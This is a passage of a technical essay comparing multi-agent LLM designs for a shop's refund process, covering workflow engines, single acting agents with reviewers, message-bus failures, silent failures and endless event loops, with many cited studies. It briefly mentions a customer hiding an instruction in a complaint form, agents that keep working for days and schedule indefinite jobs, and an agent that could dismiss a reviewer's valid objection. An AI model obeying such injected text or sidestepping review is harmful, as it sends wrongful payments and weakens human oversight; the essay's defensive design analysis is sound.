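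They implemented both the single agent and the framed process but didn't measure correctness, because simple simulators stood in for the outside services. They compared only how much logic each design spells out, using the score √(A² + B² + C²), where A counts computations on data, B counts activities, and C counts branches, parallel paths and loops. The single agent has one activity and scores 1, while the framed process has counts of 6, 7 and 4 and scores about 10. The score roughly indicates how much somebody has to write and maintain, but not which design is better.

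### The price of planning ahead

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of North Carolina and the workflow-software company Workato, provides the best comparison of planning ahead with deciding along the way. It covers 650 company procedures and 3,220 test runs with different inputs and error conditions. In one setting, a model wrote the complete workflow before it saw any input, and the workflow then ran without further model calls. In the other, the model chose one action at a time and saw each result before choosing the next. Both settings used the same 64 tools. The main score averages whether the run followed the reference procedure and whether it made the right changes to outside systems.

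Across three models, deciding step by step took 23.2 times as many model calls as planning ahead and generated 3.64 times as much text. It was also more accurate for every model tested, by 41 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two in their reasoning modes. Claude Opus 5 scored about 60% when it planned ahead and 68% when it decided step by step.

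The ratio of 23.2 depends on how often each plan is reused. Each plan served about five test runs, and the saving grows with every further case that uses the same plan. However, these plans contained no agents, and a refund process would still need model calls in several of its steps.

Most of the accuracy gap seems to come from badly formed plans. Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing them run, which raised accuracy by 6 points on average. In the three models they examined closely, about 93% of the gain came from repairing invalid workflows, often because a step had the wrong inputs or referred incorrectly to an earlier result. Ordinary checks could have caught all of these faults before the workflow ran.

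A company that uses a fixed refund process would normally have people write and test it, and the benchmark doesn't measure that. Its answer key consists of existing fixed workflows, so a correct fixed plan exists for every test run. The 8.5-point loss therefore applies to a plan that a strong model writes in one attempt. A plan written by people has a different drawback, which the shop faces when a case arrives that the plan doesn't cover.

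In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had models translate old business programs into Python. Either code followed a fixed order that people had designed, or the model decided when to edit, check and retry. Everything else stayed the same. Fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and companies pay for. It also passed slightly more individual tests, for example 96.9% against 96.4% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But more programs passed all their tests under model control, 93.7% against 91.0% with that model, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Lwin and Kumar emphasise that fixed control was steadier in the worst runs, where it led by a percentage point or less. Model control did better on the measure closest to what a customer mostly cares about, which is whether the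 whole case came out right.

*Good to Go* (2026) proposes using a model once to work out a task, recording the steps, and repeating them later without a model. This suits reports and routine checks, but such a recording can adapt very little. For example, the paper leaves for future work a check that a file exists before a step uses it.

### Cases nobody foresaw

People who prefer event-driven systems object that a fixed process breaks when something unexpected happens, and process researchers have made some of the best statements of this objection. Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, describe a conventional process model as a closed world, where an unplanned situation can only end in an error and a call for help. In most companies, a few common variants of a process cover most cases, while employees handle the many kinds of rare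 cases by hand. Dumas and colleagues likewise note that an automated system may halt when no procedure fits.

Suppose the bicycle-rack customer writes on day 7 that the rack also has a cracked weld and asks for an exchange. The process above has no branch for that, so the engine stops and alerts an employee. With event-driven agents, the message would go onto the bus, and an agent might respond sensibly. But there might be no agent that subscribes to such messages, and then the €60 goes out anyway. Where money is involved, stopping seems safer, provided that such cases are rare. If a third of complaints needed an employee, the shop would have automated very little.

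The other common objection is that the central controller becomes a bottleneck. This objection is stronger when the controller is a model than when it is code. The orchestrators that did worse in SAP's tests with 200 agents were models choosing which agents to call, which a fixed process doesn't do. Workflow engines also spread their work. In Temporal, workers take tasks from queues and operators can add more workers, according to AI Engineer's account of a workshop. The team that maintains the process is a likelier bottleneck, if ten departments have to ask it for every change.

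### Letting agents bend the process

CUGA FLO, a system by Fournier and Limonad of IBM, aims to handle rare cases while keeping a process engine in control. The engine pauses at chosen points and calls agents for advice. Some agents carry out tasks and others choose a branch at a gateway. A "flow agent" can recommend changing the process by skipping, swapping, adding or removing steps, jumping ahead, or ending the case. Ordinary software checks each recommendation against a list of permitted changes, and the engine makes the change if it is permitted.

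The safety of this arrangement depends on what the list allows. A flow agent with permission to jump ahead could skip the supervisor's approval, even though Fournier and Limonad describe the order of steps as inviolable. The fallback can also cause harm. If an agent recommends a change that the list forbids, the software substitutes a safe default, such as continuing. If the forbidden recommendation was to end a suspicious case, continuing would send the money. They demonstrate the system on a small loan-approval example, which shows that the parts work together but not how often the agents change the process wisely.

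A looser approach is to give agents the rules and trust them to comply. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., 2026) uses the term "framed autonomy" for agents that choose their own actions within limits set by the organisation, but leaves open how to enforce those limits. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann et al., 2026) describes a shared store of individual rules that SAP's researchers extract from diagrams and policies. One rule might allow invoice differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, while another sends anything involving medical equipment to compliance staff. A change to a rule reaches every agent at once. The store informs agents but doesn't formally constrain them, so it is similar to the second lamp design, where the agent had the rules and still missed 42% of the required actions. It seems useful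 for helping an agent judge an unusual complaint, but a poor way to enforce the €50 limit.

### A bus for messages, an engine for each case

Companies can use both a bus and an engine. *AgentR* (2026) describes a system for reviewing scientific literature in which a queue passes work to separate worker programs, while a database stores the state of each review. DZone, a site for software developers, outlines an order process on AWS that connects to Amazon's event bus and pauses until news of the shipment arrives.

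At the refund desk, the carrier would publish its delivery record on the bus as before. A small program would read the event, find the case number and pass the record to the engine, which would resume the paused case 4417. AWS calls this kind of pause a callback. The engine would then publish "refund approved" and "refund sent", so the agent that looks for frequently late carriers could still subscribe without any change to the process.

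This arrangement also helps when the customer's withdrawal and the supervisor's approval arrive out of order on day 11. An engine records both in one history, and the code can check for a withdrawal immediately before it sends the money. But the withdrawal still has to travel over the bus, and if it reaches the engine a second after the payment step starts, the customer gets the €60 anyway.

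## The case for one acting agent with advisers

Both designs described so far split the work of a refund among agents that each change something. One registers the complaint, one sends the money and one writes to the customer. Other engineers would let a single agent make all the changes and restrict the rest to reading, checking and advising. They call any action that changes something outside the agent a write, whether it edits a file, updates a customer record or pays a refund. Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argued for the single-agent approach to writes in two articles.

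### How parallel agents come to conflict

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines two agents building a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. One misreads its instructions and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to combine the results. Sending every agent the original request only partly helps, because in a real system the request usually comes out of a long conversation and several tool results, and any detail in them could change its meaning. Yan therefore argues that agents should share their full histories instead of single messages.

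Even then, agents that work at the same time can't see each other's unfinished work. Every action involves what Yan calls "implicit decisions", such as the choice of the game's visual style, and two agents may make them differently. The simplest remedy is to have one agent do the whole task in order. It can still use helpers that answer questions, which is how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code mostly used them at the time.

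Suppose a customer-service agent at the refund desk can grant small credits. On day 5 it refunds the €15 express fee because the parcel was late. Meanwhile, the decision agent proposes a €60 refund that includes the express fee. Both choices are reasonable, but the customer gets the fee back twice. Neither agent mentioned its assumption, so their messages don't contradict each other, and a database that guards against simultaneous changes would accept both refunds.

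Yan's article contains no measurements, but *CooperBench* (2026) compared one coding agent building two software features with a pair of agents building one each. The pairs did worse with every model, and letting them communicate didn't help. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share work.

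### Advisers that leave the acting to one agent

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found some multi-agent setups that work, provided that "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes changes. After Devin writes a code change, a second agent reviews it and finds two bugs on average. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

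The review worked best when the reviewer had seen none of the writer's earlier work. Models make poorer decisions as their input grows, an effect known as context rot, and an agent that has coded for hours has a lot of input. The reviewer starts with only the change and looks up whatever else it needs. It can also flag a problem with an instruction that the writer accepted. The writer then decides which findings to act on, because its context includes the user's request.

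I think this is consistent with Yan's earlier advice to share everything, because an agent that acts needs the full history, while a critic can benefit from not having it.

In a second arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for this role, partly because it did not consult the stronger model at the right times. Pairs of strong models did better. A refund desk could require a consultation for every refund above, say, €200, rather than leave that decision to the cheaper model.

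Cognition also runs manager agents that split large jobs among child agents. Yan counts this as support for the single-writer rule, but it seems closer to an exception because the child agents carry out the work. Yan still dismisses networks of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction".

All these results come from one company's software work with its own product. Yan doesn't explain how Cognition counted the bugs, how many of the reviewer's warnings were false, or how much worse the reviewer did when it had the writer's history. Code is easier to correct than a payment, since a team can revise it many times before anybody uses it.

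### When several agents beat one

A broader comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The five designs are:

- a single agent;
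- independent agents, where three agents work separately and a last step joins their answers without comparing them;
- centralised agents, where an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results;
- decentralised agents, where three agents debate for three rounds;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

Every design had the same prompts and tools and an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But the token budgets don't seem to have been fully matched, because the single agent had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised group, even though the two succeeded about equally often. The groups must have used tokens that the budget didn't count.

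| Tasks | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

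The financial questions divide well because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

A refund is mostly sequential, like the crafting tasks, although agents could collect records from the carrier and the warehouse in parallel. The office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, are probably the closest match to a refund, and most designs scored within a few points of one another on them.

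Large groups of agents can also be good at searching. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that results kept improving as more agents shared a datastore, up to 128. It attributes the poor results of earlier large groups to agents reading unlimited amounts of each other's output. Adding an agent that failed at every step made almost no difference, because no other agent waited for it. This supports using many agents to read, but it may not apply to agents that act, because a wrong payment does more harm than a useless search.

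Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted whether the best group of agents would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of models with software or command-line tasks. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and the threshold comes from dividing two estimates, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The journal version describes it as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

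Kim and colleagues' fitted equation is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success and picked the best design 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added very little. When they tried the equation on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly picked the hybrid for all three.

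### What "17.2 times" counts

The study's error amplification figures estimate how much extra computing work results from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The figure is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised agents, 5.1 for hybrids, 7.8 for decentralised agents and 17.2 for independent agents. This does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

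Kim and colleagues report a much smaller ratio for failed tasks, with groups failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. On average, independent agents failed 63% of tasks, centralised agents 54% and the single agent 53%.

The larger measure is also hard to interpret. Independent agents get the highest score, even though they exchange no messages and have no coordination failures in the same paper's classification of errors. The paper's explanation is that nobody checks their mistakes before they reach the final answer. That is plausible and a reason to have a checker, but the shop can't use the 17.2 figure to predict how many more wrong refunds it would get.

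### A test with simulated customers

None of those tasks included a customer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on airline, retail and telecom support, with a language model playing the customer. It compared a single agent with a group of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent with sole access to the tools, and a policy adviser.

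The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and industry and tied in the other. On retail tasks with four OpenAI and Google models, the single agent succeeded 68% to 80% of the time and the group 25% to 48%. The rule predicted a gain for the group in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45%, but the group did worse by 13 and 22 points. The tie became a 10-point win for the group when a different model played the customer.

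Much of the loss came from conversations in which the group ran out of budget, even though its limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for three combinations, the group at best tied with the single agent.

This result is weaker evidence against advisers than it seems. The group did have one acting agent and one adviser, but the acting agent didn't talk to the customer or plan the work, and the orchestrator, which did both, had never seen the tool definitions. Only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders to change something went through exactly as written. Some named tools that didn't exist, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share that went through as written to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment. The result suggests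 that having a single acting agent is not enough if that agent doesn't understand the case.

The adviser didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes either. The group made them in 43 of its 1,950 conversations and the single agent in 55, a difference that could be chance. The group failed to make a required change in 268 cases, compared with 126 for the single agent.

Yang and Shi summarise two earlier findings that are more encouraging for this view. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found that in airline and retail tasks, each mistaken change cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while errors in reading mattered little. When Kang and colleagues (2026) added a checker that reads the conversation, the share of airline tasks solved in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. A specialised checker may therefore help where a general policy adviser did not.

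### What goes wrong between agents

*Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), an early catalogue of such failures, lists 14 kinds in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. At the refund desk, specification fails if nobody tells the decision agent about express fees. Agents are misaligned if the payment agent ignores a note from the evidence agent, and verification fails if a checker approves €240 without opening the carrier's record. The groups are still useful, but companies have since replaced the models behind those systems, so the catalogue can't show how often each failure happens today.

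In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) looked at the software around the models. They selected 944 reports about multi-agent behaviour from 22,848 closed reports in 21 projects. Problems with running and coordinating the agents made up 22.0% of the 944, and problems with memory and shared state made up 14.7%. The largest type of running and coordination problem, with 62 reports, was failed handoffs and other coordination failures. One user found that a second agent often couldn't see what the first had stored.

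These figures are counts of what developers reported, not failure rates, and 13% of the reports were requests for new features. They still show that some of the problems are in the programs that connect agents, and a better model wouldn't fix those. A single acting agent needs fewer of these connections, although an adviser's answer can still fail to reach it.

### Authority, long cases and stronger models

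Companies often don't let the employee who approves a payment also send it, so that one mistaken or dishonest person can't do both. This separation matters even when employees share all their information. An agent with access to complaints, delivery records and the bank would undo it. If a customer hid an instruction in the complaint form and the agent followed it, the agent could both approve and send the payment.

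Supporters can answer that one acting agent doesn't need every permission. The shop's payment service could refuse any request that the supervisor hasn't approved for that case and amount. This seems sufficient for a refund, but not for a claim that involves both an insurer and a repair firm. Each will insist on updating its own records, so the claim needs at least two agents that can change records.

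A long case can also outgrow one agent's context, the input that its model can read at once. Case 4417 has nine events and would probably fit in full, but a disputed insurance claim with months of letters and surveyors' reports might not. Yan suggests using another model to compress the history into key events and decisions, and admits that this is hard to get right. The summary could drop a date or reference number, a risk that Ding and colleagues warn about.

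It's unclear whether stronger models will make one agent or a group the better choice. If one agent can handle nearly every complaint, others have little to add. But the three newer models in Kim and colleagues' web-research test all did better in groups, scoring 48% to 50% in the best group and 34% to 45% alone. Models may also learn to brief one another properly, which Yan expected to happen as a result of their getting better at communicating with people. The models in these experiments are well behind the best ones available, so a company should rerun the comparison on its own cases before settling on a design.

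### One acting agent at the refund desk

The shop would replace its intake, decision, payment and notification agents with one case agent. That agent would register the complaint, propose the €60, request the payment once the supervisor approves, and write to the customer. It would have access to the whole history of case 4417. The evidence agent would remain, but only to read records and answer questions.

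A reviewer would check the proposal before the supervisor sees it. The reviewer should get the complaint, the refund policy and the carrier's original record, but not the case agent's reasoning or the evidence agent's summary. If the summary wrongly says that the parcel never arrived, a reviewer that relies on it will probably accept a refund of €240, even though the carrier's record shows a delivery on 26 February.

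Cognition lets the writing agent decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. A case agent that handles money could use the same discretion to dismiss a valid objection, so ordinary code should pass every unresolved objection to the supervisor.

The shop could keep both its message bus and its workflow engine. The single-writer rule applies to each case separately, so a thousand complaints could have a thousand case agents working at once. If the customer complained twice about order 58213, two case agents could still refund the same purchase, because neither would have information about the other. The payment service therefore has to check what the shop has already refunded on an order.

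## Whether a message bus contains failures or hides them

The refund desk could run any of these three designs on a message bus, so all of them depend on what the bus does when an agent fails. Supporters expect it to contain the damage. Confluent says that when a worker crashes, a replacement can continue from the stored log. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* lists event-driven systems among those that may not need circuit breakers, a standard safeguard, because "built-in failure isolation and retry mechanisms are often sufficient". Both arguments are largely right about agents that crash, but much less convincing about agents that keep working after a fact has gone missing.

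### What the standard tools detect

Suppose the evidence agent crashes on day 5, just after the carrier's record arrives. Engineers have several tools for handling such a crash, each triggered by a particular signal.

A timeout makes a program waiting for a reply give up after a set time and treat the request as failed. The right time is hard to choose for an agent, which may need ten seconds for one complaint and four minutes for the next. Microsoft warns that long timeouts tie up memory and connections that unrelated parts of the system need.

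A retry repeats a failed attempt in case the cause was temporary. The evidence agent retries automatically when it restarts from its saved position.

Some messages fail every time, perhaps because they contain a character that crashes the agent's software. A dead-letter queue holds such messages separately so that an employee or another program can examine them. According to the manual page *Dead Letter Exchanges*, RabbitMQ, another open-source message broker, can move a message there when the receiver rejects it, it expires, its queue is too long, or it has returned to the queue more often than a set limit allows. The move can lose messages because, by default, RabbitMQ deletes the original without waiting for confirmation that the dead-letter queue has stored the copy.

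A circuit breaker sits between an agent and a service such as the bank and counts failed calls. If too many fail within a set period, it blocks further calls. After a pause, it lets a few through as a test and resumes normal service if they succeed. This keeps a thousand waiting refunds from overloading a bank server while it restarts.

Separate worker pools limit how far an overload spreads. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* is named after the walls that divide a ship's hull so that one leak doesn't sink the ship. If complaints and supplier payments each have their own queue and workers, a surge of complaints after Christmas can't use up the workers that pay suppliers.

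Format checks compare a message with an agreed list of fields and types. In one report that Rehman and colleagues collected, a manager agent sent structured data where the receiving program expected plain text, and the check caught the mismatch.

Together, these tools handle the crash well. The bus keeps the carrier's record, the other agents continue with other cases, and the evidence agent finishes the job after it restarts. If it can't, the record goes to the dead-letter queue with the reason attached.

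### A message with one sentence missing

Suppose the evidence agent keeps running but leaves out the sentence "Customer had paid for express delivery". The message still has its identifier, its two dates and a readable summary. It arrives on time, so no timeout expires. The decision agent accepts it, so the bus doesn't retry it or send it to the dead-letter queue. A circuit breaker would count a success, and the format check passes because the summary is still text.

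The decision agent then leaves out the €15 express fee and proposes €45 instead of €60. That is below the €50 limit, so no supervisor reviews it. The customer receives €15 too little, but the case closes six days sooner than it would have and none of the monitoring shows a problem.

A silent failure raises no error, so the process carries on. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) contrasts agents with conventional microservices, where errors are typically explicit and come with a code. In one case collected by Rehman and colleagues, a user had specified a web domain for a task, but the agents kept using example.com.

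In networks of small services, engineers treat an unusual pattern of calls as a sign of trouble, but this warning is also less reliable with agents. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared repeated runs of 12 multi-agent systems on a scale where 1 means identical. The runs scored 0.86 on average for which agents contacted each other, but 0.65 for the order of contact, so an unusual order is weak evidence of a fault. The exception was a travel planner whose software made the agents take turns, which scored 1 on both measures. An unusual order would therefore still be a useful warning at a refund desk with a fixed process.

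### An experiment with damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested what happens when messages between agents get lost or damaged. They ran agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, which covered online shopping, shop administration, a web forum, software repair and office work. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and built three layouts in AutoGen:

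- sequential, where a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides;
- hierarchical, where a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides;
- flat, which is the sequential chain plus a second path that takes the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

A program between sender and receiver interfered with the messages at one of three points. At the refund desk, these would be the request to the evidence agent, the carrier's reply, and the finished evidence sent to the decision agent. Zhou and colleagues did not interfere with the first instruction, because without it the agents might never start.

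In the main experiment, one type of fault removed the request. The other five affected the finished evidence by removing it, holding it past its deadline, replacing it with an outdated version, changing its content, or cutting part of the content while keeping the message readable. In total, 15,882 faults reached their targets, and the task failed in 80.2% of those runs.

Some tasks would have failed even without a fault, so Zhou and colleagues also calculated failure rates for only the tasks that the same agents completed without one. With a fault, the sequential and hierarchical layouts failed about 97% of these tasks, while the flat layout failed between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

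Roughly two-thirds of the failures (8,335) had records complete enough to show whether anything raised an alarm. Of these, 20.7% were silent, meaning that nothing did. Where part of the content was missing, 76.2% were silent.

A run can count as a failure here even when its answer is correct, because the scoring also requires supporting evidence. In one forum task, the message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted it anyway, so the run failed despite its correct final answer. At the refund desk, a correct €60 refund without the carrier's record would concern an auditor more than the customer.

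The damage from each fault also depended on the task. In the flat layout, changing the evidence ruined 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs. Cutting part of the evidence ruined 53.0% of shopping runs and every software repair. A company therefore can't assume that the most harmful fault in another company's process will also be the most harmful in its own.

### Why the layout mattered more than the model

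Across all the faults, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential layout and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Zhou and colleagues also compared 1,408 situations tested with every layout and model. Switching to the flat layout fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models fixed 0.2% to 4.5%.

The experiment's design explains much of this gap. Five of the six faults damaged the finished evidence, which the flat layout's second path had already copied. When the fault came earlier and both paths carried the same damage, the flat layout was less than one percentage point better. None of the three models is among the strongest available, but a stronger model couldn't use evidence that never reached it either.

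The second path barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. The flat layout avoided many visible failures, so silent ones made up about half of its remaining failures, compared with under a fifth in the sequential layout.

Agents could sometimes recover without a second path if they still had a reason to look again. In the shop-administration tasks, the worker consulted the website repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs with the DeepSeek model in which one reply from the site went missing. In 82 of them, a later reply contained a table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without such a reply failed. When the finished evidence went missing instead, the worker had already stopped, and the sequential and hierarchical layouts never succeeded. The evidence agent at the refund desk might ask the carrier again while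 it is still collecting records, but after it has published "evidence collected", nobody else has the job of asking.

### Resending a message and checking its content

Zhou and colleagues tested two protections in another 1,098 runs. The first resends a message that gets no response and discards extra copies so the receiver doesn't repeat the action. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and, if not, fetches the evidence again from the source.

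Resending recovered 72 of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and checking recovered the other 34. No failure was recoverable by both. A check can't inspect a message that never arrives, and resending an incomplete message delivers the same incomplete message. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages, and checking raised it from 55.6% to 100% for partly missing content. These 100% rates come from one family of tasks. On a set of forum tasks, checking raised success with missing content from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

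Correct results can also hide the fact that an agent accepted bad evidence. In one test of the flat layout without protection, every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The runs still succeeded because the second path supplied the right evidence in time. Checking removed these mistakes, but the success rate couldn't show the improvement because it was already 100%.

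Both protections fail when the fault reaches every source of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested this by spreading the damage step by step, with 18 runs for each combination:

| Where the damage reached | Sequential, with both protections | Flat, with both protections |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 18 of 18 succeeded | 18 of 18 |
| First handoff and every refetched copy | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
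| Every path | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

At the refund desk, fetching the carrier's record a second time helps if the evidence agent dropped the sentence about express delivery, but not if the carrier's system never recorded the service. The shop's order system would be a better second source because it records the customer's payment for express delivery and doesn't depend on the carrier.

The check also needs a list of what to look for. The shop could add a required field, "express delivery: yes or no", so that an ordinary format check would reject a message without it. This takes little work and is probably the most useful change a refund desk could make to its messages. But somebody has to foresee which facts matter, and an agent may fill in the field with a guess. Refetching also takes fairly few resources if it happens only after a failed check. In clean runs, this used 13% to 15% fewer web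 requests than refetching every time.

### What a persistent bus would change

Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged messages on their way between agents. They didn't compare message buses or measure how often such damage happens in practice. Even so, their list of faults makes it possible to work out where a bus that stores its messages, such as Kafka, would help:

| Fault | Share of recorded failures that were silent | Likely effect of a persistent bus |
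|---|---|---|
| Request never arrives | 2.3% | mostly removes it, because the message waits for the receiver |
| Evidence never arrives | 0% | mostly removes it, for the same reason |
| Evidence misses its deadline | 0% | saves the message, but it may still be late |
| Outdated evidence arrives | 10.0% | may add to it, because subscribers can read old events again |
| Evidence has changed content | 26.3% | leaves it |
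| Evidence has missing content | 76.2% | leaves it |

A persistent message bus mainly removes faults that would raise an alarm anyway and leaves most silent faults in place. At-least-once delivery also introduces duplicate messages, which matter most when a message triggers a payment.

A bus protects the content of messages once it has received them, but ordinary network software already does much of that. In a separate set of 3,600 runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself. They recorded no effect on the messages that the agents received in 36% of the runs, and damaged network packets never reached an agent as altered text. Missing and altered facts are therefore more likely to come from the programs and agents that write the messages. If the evidence agent publishes an incomplete summary, the bus will store it unchanged and deliver it again on every replay.

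A bus can also make a failure harder to notice. In the experiment, lost evidence was always noticed, presumably because another agent needed it to continue. Under choreography, there may be no program waiting for the evidence. If the evidence agent stops on a Friday evening, the carrier's system can keep publishing records and the bus will confirm each one, so no call fails and there is no error to report. The records are safe, but the shop may not find out that the agent has stopped until a customer asks about a refund.

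Operators can catch this by measuring how far each subscriber has fallen behind, especially the age of its oldest unread event. That would reveal the stopped evidence agent within minutes, but not an agent that reads an event, marks it as finished and fails to publish a result, because such an agent has no unread events. To catch that failure, the shop needs a timer on each case, for example one that raises an alert if "evidence collected" hasn't appeared two days after the carrier's record. A workflow engine can run that timer, but under choreography somebody has to build a separate program for it, which must include much of the list of steps.

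### Silent failures in a running system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over about eight weeks in one personal assistant with around 40 scheduled jobs. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The assistant's 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures.

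Many of the causes had little to do with language models. One component couldn't find a file it needed, so it ran without its filter for five days and recorded the switch in a log line that nobody read. In another incident, the monitoring script kept crashing for a week. Wu also found 67 checks that had been testing nothing for months. The remedy was to break the system on purpose and see whether each check raised an alarm. The refund desk could do the same by sending through a test complaint with the express delivery left out.

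Wu built the system and classified the incidents with help from an AI model, without independent reviewers. The collection includes only silent failures, so it can't show what share of all failures are silent. As a rough guide, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks, or about one in six. Those runs involved security-focused tasks, so a refund desk's rate could be quite different.

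### Events that trigger each other

In an event loop, one agent's output triggers a second agent, whose output triggers the first again. Suppose the decision agent can publish "more evidence needed" when a record seems insufficient. The evidence agent asks the carrier again, receives the same record and publishes another "evidence collected" event. The decision agent still finds the record insufficient and publishes "more evidence needed" again.

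Neither agent has crashed, and every message is valid. Each message also counts as new, so software that discards duplicates lets it through. The loop results from two subscriptions, which different employees may have set up months apart, so it may not appear in any single program. Restarting the agents won't end the loop, because the bus still has the latest event and they will resume from it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports researchers' four attempts to trap agents in endless work on the chat service Discord. In the first, an agent told to watch its files until nothing changed sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which is a small amount for that period. One of them also scheduled a job to check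 for new messages indefinitely. An agent that calls paid services in every round would run up a much larger bill.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for such loops in the code of 6,549 agent projects. Their scanner flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In 14, agents could talk to each other with no limit on turns, and in 17 a failed step could repeat forever. An assistant published by NVIDIA prompted its model to "Respond with a real output" after every empty reply, with no limit on attempts.

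Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but this is probably an underestimate. The scanner looked for loops visible in a project's source code and left out agents that merely fail to make progress. It would probably miss a loop between two separately installed agents connected only through a bus.

Most agent frameworks already offer limits, but as Hou and colleagues point out, a limit helps only if it covers the whole loop. For example, limiting the evidence agent to 20 steps per run won't stop the loop if that agent finishes each run in five steps and the decision agent keeps starting new runs.

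### Limits that stop a loop

A hop count travels with an event and goes up by one each time the event triggers another program. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* describes one for Lambda, a service that runs code whenever an event arrives. After about 16 runs in one chain, AWS blocks the next run and notifies the customer. AWS (2026) extended the feature to all its commercial regions in August, and it is on by default.

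This protection has gaps. AWS can follow the count only through certain services, so it misses loops that pass through its DynamoDB database. The email alert can take up to three and a half hours, although a usage metric records the stop immediately. The count also restarts whenever a chain leaves the system and comes back. If the notification agent emails a customer who is on holiday, the automatic reply may enter the complaint form as a new event with a count of zero. The intake agent then acknowledges that event, which triggers another automatic reply.

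A budget per case closes that gap if the intake agent recognises the reply as part of case 4417. The shop could allow each case 30 agent runs and €5 of model use. Ordinary code should track the totals and stop the agents when a case reaches either limit, because each agent in the loop has a reason to continue.

Expiry is less suitable for long processes. A time limit on each message won't stop a loop, because every round creates a new message. The limit has to apply to the whole case, but a limit short enough to stop a loop within an hour would also close a case that is waiting six days for a supervisor.

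Software can also look for repetition directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing an agent's latest action with its recent ones, either exactly or by similarity of meaning, and stepping in when several steps bring no progress. Exact comparison would miss an agent that rewords its request every time. At the refund desk, progress is easy to define as the arrival of a new document. If three rounds of "evidence collected" bring none, the decision agent should have to decide or pass the case to an employee.

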